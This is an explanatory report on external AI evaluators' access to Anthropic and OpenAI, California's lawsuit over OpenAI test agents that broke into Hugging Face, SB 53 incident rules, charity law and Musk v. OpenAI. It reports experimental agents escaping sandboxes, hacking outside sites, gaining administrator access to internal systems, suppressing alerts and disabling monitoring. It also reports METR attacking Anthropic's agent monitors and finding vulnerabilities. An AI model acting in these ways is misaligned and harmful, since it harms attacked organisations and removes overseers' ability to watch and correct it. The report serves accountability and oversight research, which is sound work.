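CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe Anthropic's agreement of 15 October. OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

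| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company laptops | Six people for four months |
| Records | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues, apart from some categories such as model architecture | Employees whom OpenAI has selected |
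| Publication | No prior approval, with redactions only for narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining redactions | METR may describe them and say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

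Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's restrictions on talking to staff are the most serious difference for a potential whistleblower. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager would therefore have to let the company know first. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but that doesn't help someone who wants to remain unnoticed. Von Arx also says none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

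Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered a test to run without monitoring, and no record of the order survives. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule reasonably prevents evaluators from publishing rumours, but it also lets the company keep an employee's account out of a report when there is no other evidence.

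The other three organisations have different tasks at OpenAI:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones points out that OpenAI describes the scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitors.
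- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate. In 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether to release a model, which is the closest any of the four comes to checking a published commitment.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than auditing.

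Critics say OpenAI has gone back on Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the evaluators well chosen, but agrees that it does not give them employee-level access. The November terms fall short of what Altman described. But he set no deadline, and OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it is too early to say the company has broken the promise.

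### What METR's access to Anthropic produced

METR had tested Anthropic's internal systems before the October agreement. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider could hardly have found these from Anthropic's published documents.

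METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it non-public evidence, including a fuller version of the report, for a review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month. METR could therefore judge what Anthropic had left out as well as what it had published. Readers can't examine that evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

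On 20 October METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, and on 5 November it published a review of the section on automated research and development. The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced employee-level access, so METR probably did much of the work under earlier terms. That makes the review weak evidence of whether the new arrangement works. A better test will be whether METR publishes something damaging that it learned from Anthropic's staff and could not have learned from any document.

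### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. One of its four commitments is to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to Koch, President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that the accord itself sets no legal penalty for companies that ignore it.

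On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against.

Hiring an auditor is also easier than giving one useful access. OpenAI has already said its November programme supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, even though the programme falls short of what Altman promised. A company could probably meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review in which the auditor never speaks freely to staff.

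### What clear contact rules would contain

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. He says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Even if OpenAI was right to fire the three, its other employees can't tell from its public statements which conversations would get them fired.

Companies have good reasons to limit these conversations. An evaluator's employee might later work for a rival, and evaluators are themselves targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. In describing its safeguards, METR (2026) says that it carries out security tests and audits at least once a year. A company can protect its secrets and still let staff speak openly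 if its rules settle a few points in advance:

- The rules name the evaluator's staff who are cleared to receive confidential information. Clearing a whole organisation is riskier because people move. Greenblatt, for example, has since left Redwood for METR.
- Any employee may talk to those people about safety, including without telling a manager. The rules list the few subjects that remain off limits, and a named person quickly answers questions about borderline cases.
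- The company provides a secure messaging channel and says in writing whether staff may use Signal or disappearing messages. The channel keeps records that the company can open only for a stated reason, so that the records can clear an employee as well as incriminate one without exposing every conversation to managers.
- Employees who reveal too much by mistake can report it without losing their jobs. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but a written rule would tell staff what counts as one.
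- Nothing in the rules restricts reports to regulators or other authorities, and the rules remind staff that a conversation with an evaluator may not have the same legal protection.
- Before firing anyone over contact with an evaluator, the company gives them the allegation in writing and lets them answer it. Someone outside their chain of command reviews the decision, and the evaluator learns that it has lost a source.

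## Enforcement by attorneys general and regulators

Attorneys general and regulators can penalise a company for breaking a promise or order it to change, while evaluators and journalists can only expose the breach. Officials can also demand records that the company would not volunteer, and a whistleblower can tell them which records to ask for.

Six bodies of law matter most for AI companies' published commitments.

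| Law | Who enforces it | What they must prove | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A large frontier developer departed from its own framework, misled the public about catastrophic risk, or failed to publish a document or report an incident | $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | California's attorney general and some local prosecutors | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus court orders and the return of money |
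| Public nuisance | The same | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that a community or many people share | An order to end the nuisance |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them | Usually an order for a first offence, then more than $50,000 for each breach of the order |
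| Charity law | Attorneys general of the states where a charity operates or is incorporated | Directors departed from the charity's purpose or misused its assets | Court orders, including the removal of directors |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A developer of a general-purpose model broke the Act's rules, deliberately or through negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

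SB 53 cases are the simplest to prove because departing from the framework is itself a violation. Kodama and Chen explain that the penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to a maximum of $1 million. No SB 53 penalty appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months, including for the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers a wide range of conduct. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that a business meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. The law also bans "unlawful" business practices, so the state can treat a breach of another statute, such as a computer-crime law, as unfair competition. Federal law has a similar test for deception, but its initial enforcement is weaker because the FTC usually has to obtain an order before it can seek penalties.

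### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for records. On 16 November, he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bonta brought claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. He did not seek SB 53's larger penalties, possibly because many of the promises at issue appear outside the document that OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53.

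#### The deception claim

The California Attorney General contrasts OpenAI's assurances of strict control, constant oversight and secure sandboxes with how the company ran its tests. He writes that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

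One of those policies is apparently the Preparedness Framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

If OpenAI told the public that it followed its Preparedness Framework, its failure to do so is evidence of deception. Bonta can therefore use the framework against OpenAI even though SB 53 probably doesn't require the company to comply with it.

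OpenAI has conceded that some of its monitoring did not run during the tests, but it still has possible defenses. The court will have to examine exactly what OpenAI said and when, and "constant oversight" may be Bonta's paraphrase of something more careful. OpenAI could argue that some statements described only its released products, or expressed a goal rather than a fact. It could also argue that few people choose ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models. That argument is less convincing for business customers, who might reasonably care whether a supplier can contain its own hacking agents.

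#### The 80 losses of control

OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the total counts cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Without a published definition of "lost control", the total could include both serious break-ins and agents that briefly reached a website they should not have.

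Bonta alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the state disagrees, pointing to an OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026.

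The gap between 27 and 80 shows how much a regulator can learn by asking, but it does not prove deception. OpenAI had no general duty to publish every incident, so the state would need to show that the company implied its list was complete or used the list to make its testing look safer than it was.

Employees could probably supply some of the missing information. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI has denied firing anyone for raising concerns. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code could protect employees who respond.

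#### The dispute over the subpoena

Bonta says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with his subpoena. He alleges that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and that, apart from public material, it sent only redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

A briefing is a poor substitute for records because the company decides what to talk about. But 47 days is not long for a large company to answer a broad demand, and lawyers often negotiate over what a subpoena covers. Without seeing the subpoena and OpenAI's replies, outsiders can't tell whether the company was obstructive or just slow.

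The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get the records. In discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and penalise it for refusing. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead to a fuller account of what happened and a court order to improve monitoring and safeguards. Myrow adds that court cases can reveal what happens inside technology companies, but only if the parties don't settle before trial.

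#### The nuisance claim

Public nuisance law covers harm to a community, such as pollution of a river. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing.

This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised, so it could also work against a company that had promised nothing. But it applies nuisance law in an unfamiliar setting. OpenAI could argue that the known victims were particular organisations and that the harm to everyone else is still hypothetical. It could also say that it has fixed the problem, which would leave the court little to order. Bonta would presumably answer that more than 80 losses of control show a continuing practice. He also cites OpenAI's report in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring,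 according to the Associated Press.

#### What the state wants and how OpenAI has answered

Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the alleged nuisance. He also wants civil penalties, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

The profits may be hard to calculate. OpenAI does not sell its internal tests, so the state would have to connect them to product revenue, perhaps by showing that OpenAI reached the market sooner because it skipped safeguards.

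OpenAI has responded mainly by listing the steps it took afterwards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. These steps are relevant to what a court should order now, but they don't address the allegation that earlier statements were false.

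OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out has some basis, because Anthropic and Meta have reported that their systems hacked into places they should not have. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A deception claim depends on what each company told the public, and companies that had similar accidents may have made different promises.

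The case is at its earliest stage. No court appears to have ruled on any part of it by early December 2026.

### Why SB 53 did not catch the break-in

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Kodama and Chen list four kinds of critical safety incident:

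- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, fell far short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophe and did not involve a theft of model weights. It came closest to the fourth kind of incident, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But the law does not count behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED concluded that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test.

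That conclusion is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But the state would also have had to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a company's lawyers could easily have decided that it had nothing to report.

A report would have added little in this case, since OpenAI publicly disclosed what had happened within days of finding out. The duty to report would matter more for incidents that no outside victim notices. Because developers report to a state office, even a reportable incident might never become public.

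New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days. The European Code of Practice has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt, and allows five days to report them. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The break-in fits the Code's breach category better than anything in SB 53, although it is less clear how the Code applies to a model still in testing.

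#### Proposed and actual changes to the law

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. On 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

OpenAI followed on 21 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. It had opposed Wiener's first AI safety bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

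OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covered conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify. A swarm that took over OpenAI's own systems might fall outside the definition, as might the unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The amended law would probably have left out some of the 80 losses of control.

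In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports the views of Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura said the changes could protect OpenAI from competition because large companies can absorb the cost of monitoring more easily than new ones, but he also thought the protections might be necessary. The concern about start-ups is limited while SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though legislators could lower that threshold.

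OpenAI made its request near the end of the legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have become law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related bills in September. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. SB 53 prohibits large developers from ignoring their own frameworks, so these audits could in principle check whether a company keeps its promises, though they would not require it to report incidents that SB 53 leaves out.

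### How charity law won concessions from OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in 2025 without suing it. The company wanted to restructure so that its for-profit business could raise money more easily. Because a charity controlled that business, the attorneys general could have asked a court to stop the plan if they had decided it betrayed the charity's mission.

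Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, spent months reviewing the plan. They met OpenAI's lawyers in the week of their September 2025 letter to the company and told them that safety was "a non-negotiable priority", according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). They did not tell OpenAI how to make its products safer, which Bonta said they left to the company. OpenAI announced parental controls the same week, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said the company was fully committed to addressing the attorneys general's concerns.

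The restructuring went ahead that October, after OpenAI accepted conditions. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Under the terms Jennings announced, the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, directors of the for-profit company must consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

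These commitments are firmer than the ones in the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI can't change them on its own. If the committee ordered a safeguard and the company ignored it, an attorney general would have a specific breach to act on.

They also have limits. The committee is part of OpenAI, so outsiders still depend on it to notice a problem and act. It was already in place when models broke into Hugging Face nine months later, and OpenAI has not published what the committee knew about the unmonitored tests. The attorneys general lost most of their bargaining power once they let the restructuring proceed.

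In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, saying that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit showed OpenAI had abandoned its mission for profit. The coalition's statement, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (Economic Security Project, 2026), argues that the deal did not adequately protect the mission or the billions of dollars in charitable assets. Bonta's investigation that autumn shows he was still watching the company, but his lawsuit relies on other laws.

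No other frontier developer is likely to face this kind of pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI did not begin as charities, so they have no charitable mission for an attorney general to enforce.

### Other investigations and lawsuits

Several other authorities have acted against OpenAI or the wider industry. Only some of these actions concern the promises that companies make about testing.

| Action | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
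|---|---|---|
| Florida's lawsuit, 1 June | Harm from ChatGPT | No ruling has become public |
| Letter from fifteen attorneys general, 3 August | The Hugging Face break-in | No joint lawsuit has followed |
| FTC inquiry, opened after the break-in | The AI industry | Open, with no published findings |
| Lawsuits by eight attorneys general, 14 October | Harm from ChatGPT to children and other vulnerable users | At an early stage |
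| European Commission investigations | Agents that escaped tests at OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported as planned, not yet open |

The fifteen attorneys general who signed the August letter are all Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat, so concern about the break-in crosses party lines. The letter, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records. One category covers any concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing, which should include the emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring. If OpenAI destroyed such records now, a court could penalise it in a later case.

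The group also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, and to resume them only once it could show that it ran them responsibly. A letter can't compel a company to do this. A developer that never tests hacking ability won't know which safeguards a model needs, and the attorneys general partly allowed for this by not asking for a permanent halt.

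Florida had sued before the break-in. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). It also names Sam Altman personally, which may worry executives more than the amount suggests, because a penalty that is trivial for a company can be serious for an individual.

In October eight more attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. These suits concern a product that people use, not internal testing, but they could settle how specific a statement about safety must be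 before a court will call it deceptive, which matters to California's case.

Myrow reports that the FTC's inquiry covers the whole industry and that such inquiries can take years. A broad inquiry could at least show whether OpenAI's testing was unusually careless, which a lawsuit against one company can't easily do.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission's first difficulty may be jurisdiction. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for releasing a dangerous model but not for losing control of one before its release.

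### How large the penalties could be

The legal maximum is hard to judge without knowing the company's revenue. For a developer just over SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours' worth. It would be a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. The next table uses a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue and, as in California's case, two corporate defendants.

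| Penalty | Maximum | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| 80 SB 53 violations | $80 million | 35 hours |
| 80 violations of the Unfair Competition Law | $400,000 | 11 minutes |
| One million violations of the Unfair Competition Law | $5 billion | 3 months |
| 3% of turnover under the EU AI Act | $600 million | 11 days |

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum penalty depends mainly on how a court counts violations. If each loss of control is one violation, 80 of them would cost the two defendants at most $400,000 together. If each Californian customer who saw a misleading statement is a separate violation, a million customers would raise the maximum to $5 billion. A judge would probably impose far less, but the possibility gives the state bargaining power.

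Suppose the company could save $10 million by skipping a safeguard it had promised. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would still be $9 million better off after paying the maximum fine for one SB 53 violation. Under the EU's maximum of $600 million, skipping the safeguard would lose money on average if the chance of the full fine exceeded about 1.7%. SB 53's penalties are therefore too small to deter a large developer on their own, unless the state can prove many violations at once.

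A court order that delayed a frontier model by a few months could cost its developer far more than any penalty in SB 53. OpenAI has said that stronger security for training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If that is true, an order to maintain or strengthen that security would matter to the company. Discovery could also produce internal messages that worry investors and customers.

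### Whether lawsuits teach companies to promise less

Bonta can quote OpenAI's safety promises against it, which gives competitors a reason to promise less. Leading developers weakened their promises to pause development before he sued, so his lawsuit can't have caused that. Competition is enough to explain the change, but fear of liability would push companies in the same direction.

The harm done when a company withdraws a public statement depends on the kind of statement. "We monitor all dangerous tests" is a claim of fact, and if the company stops making it because it is false, the public loses only a false sense of security. "We will pause if a model reaches this level" is a commitment about the future. Withdrawing it does more damage, because staff and outsiders would have no clear standard to measure the company's conduct against. Deception claims usually threaten factual statements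 more than commitments, because a company that sincerely meant to keep a promise when it made it has a better defence than one that misdescribed what it was already doing.

Enforcement could also discourage developers from disclosing failures if only those that admit problems are sued. Bonta drew partly on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, and he would have had less evidence against a developer that had hidden similar ones. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had had none.

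Both problems are most serious when promises and disclosures are voluntary. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework but does not prevent it from publishing a weak one. Legislators could prevent that by specifying minimum content, such as a commitment to continuously monitor any test that removes a model's safeguards. They could also require developers to report every escape from a test environment, and lower the penalty for those that report promptly. A company would then gain little by promising less or by hiding an incident.

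Until such rules exist, attorneys general can limit the damage by choosing their cases carefully. A lawsuit over a false description of current practice gives companies a reason to check their statements before publishing them, whereas one over an ambitious target that a company tried and failed to meet would give others a reason not to set such targets. Most of what is public about California's case concerns statements about how OpenAI was already running its tests, so it is the kind of deception case least likely to discourage useful promises.

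## Lawsuits and campaigns by private parties

An attorney general may decide not to act on a broken promise or settle on terms that critics consider too weak. Private parties who want to go further often have no right to sue, since caring about a company's public promises isn't enough to let someone enforce them in an American court.

### Who can sue

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who feels less safe because OpenAI tested hacking agents without monitoring would struggle to show such an injury. Hugging Face could readily show one because the agents broke into its systems.

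To win a claim that a company misrepresented its safety practices, a plaintiff usually also has to show reliance, meaning that they reasonably believed the statement and lost something by acting on it. Most chatbot subscribers would have trouble showing this, because few people read a safety framework before they subscribe. A bank that chose a supplier because of the supplier's published security promises would have a stronger claim, especially if it had copied those promises into the contract.

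SB 53 gives private parties little power to enforce a company's framework. Employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can seek penalties when a company departs from its framework. A customer might instead sue under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" business practice. Courts sometimes allow that argument even when the underlying statute gives private parties no claim. But a private plaintiff, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property, and a few months' subscription fees are a small sum to sue over.

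Charity law has its own rule about who can sue, and it produced the biggest private case so far.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in August 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its promise to remain an open-source nonprofit. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a campaign of attacks that included a "fake takeover bid" (OpenAI, 2025). By the time of the trial, Musk's case had narrowed to two claims, breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a specific charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that should in fairness be returned), according to Fortune (2026).

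In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees supported Musk's side with an amicus brief, which lets people who are not parties to a case address the court. They argued that OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit's control of the company to recruit staff, and that removing this control would violate its mission. The group included Todor Markov, who accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements. The former employees probably couldn't have sued over the mission themselves, but the brief let them present their account to a judge.

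#### Why Musk was allowed to sue

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's case against OpenAI to trial, for reasons given in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). California once let only its attorney general sue to enforce a charitable trust. Since 1964 its courts have also allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as trustees, but not by the general public, to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. A court later let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship that the donor had paid for and the university had not properly filled. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk, as a donor, could sue as well.

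OpenAI objected that Musk had given most of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity. The firm legally owns the money once the donor has paid it in. The judge said that barring such donors from suing would greatly reduce enforcement of many charitable trusts. OpenAI also argued that Musk had made a general gift with no conditions. The judge left that question for trial because the evidence conflicted.

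The order is encouraging for large donors but almost nobody else. An engineer who took a lower salary because of OpenAI's mission, or a member of the public who believed in it, is in a much weaker position than a donor who paid for the company's office.

The lawsuit also produced evidence that no outsider could have found. In November 2017, after OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk about the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes: "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they converted the company three months later, "then it was a lie". The judge thought a reader could take these notes as evidence of an intention to deceive. Intent matters because California law treats a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a false statement of fact. But the notes could also mean that Brockman was reluctant to make a promise he might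 break, and OpenAI didn't create its for-profit subsidiary until 2019.

#### The verdict

The jury heard three weeks of testimony in spring 2026 and took about two hours to reject Musk's claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

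The cut-off was August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he couldn't have understood the full extent until 2023. This was hard to believe given his own public statements, such as his September 2020 comment that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

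Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. On that question, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, which makes it one of the best-funded charities in the world. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* recounts. The value of the stake only partly rebuts Molo's argument, because a rich charity can still have lost control of what it was set up to do.

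Time limits are a problem for anyone suing over a promise that a company abandons slowly. Each step may look too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the change is obvious, the first steps may be too old to sue over. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. That seems right, since Musk lost despite being the world's richest man.

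#### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal, but he had not filed a notice of appeal by about 10 August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) suggests he already had. Part of the case was still open, including antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, and a party usually has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing. Musk had asked the judge for an early final judgment on the two claims he lost, but she had not granted one. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle everything at once. xAI's appeal before the Ninth Circuit concerns a separate lawsuit about data centre trade secrets.

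An appeal would probably be difficult. The judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings about what someone knew and when. Musk's lawyers may base an argument on the unusual procedure, because an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, according to a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). But the judge adopted the finding as her own, so they would still have to show that she was wrong.

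### Injury suits and investor suits

People who have suffered harm can sue over the injury instead of the promise, and use the company's safety documents to show that it knew about the danger or had once taken more care.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In an amended complaint, they relied on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm before their son died, including by taking the subject off its list of disallowed content. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A wrongful death suit was listed in the University of Western Australia's commentary, written after the Musk verdict,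 among dozens still pending against the company.

Investors who sue must broadly prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to the share price, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Tesla shareholders sued in 2023, alleging that the company and Musk had overstated the safety of its Autopilot driving software. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in 2024. Safety claims often mix fact, opinion and prediction, and investors can usually sue only over the factual parts.

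Such suits may become more common if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, because thousands of shareholders could then say they had relied on a statement like "we monitor our most dangerous tests."

Shareholders can also put pressure on a company without going to court. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a proposal that the company report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal failed, but management can't easily ignore that much support. The same tactic would be much weaker at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

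### What campaigns can do

Campaigners don't need standing. They need an audience that can make the company do something, and their results depend heavily on whom they choose.

In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell published an open letter called *Not for Private Gain*. In it they asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and had the most power over the outcome, to keep the nonprofit in control. About two weeks later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. The letter was not the only pressure on OpenAI, since the review was already under way and Musk was suing the company.

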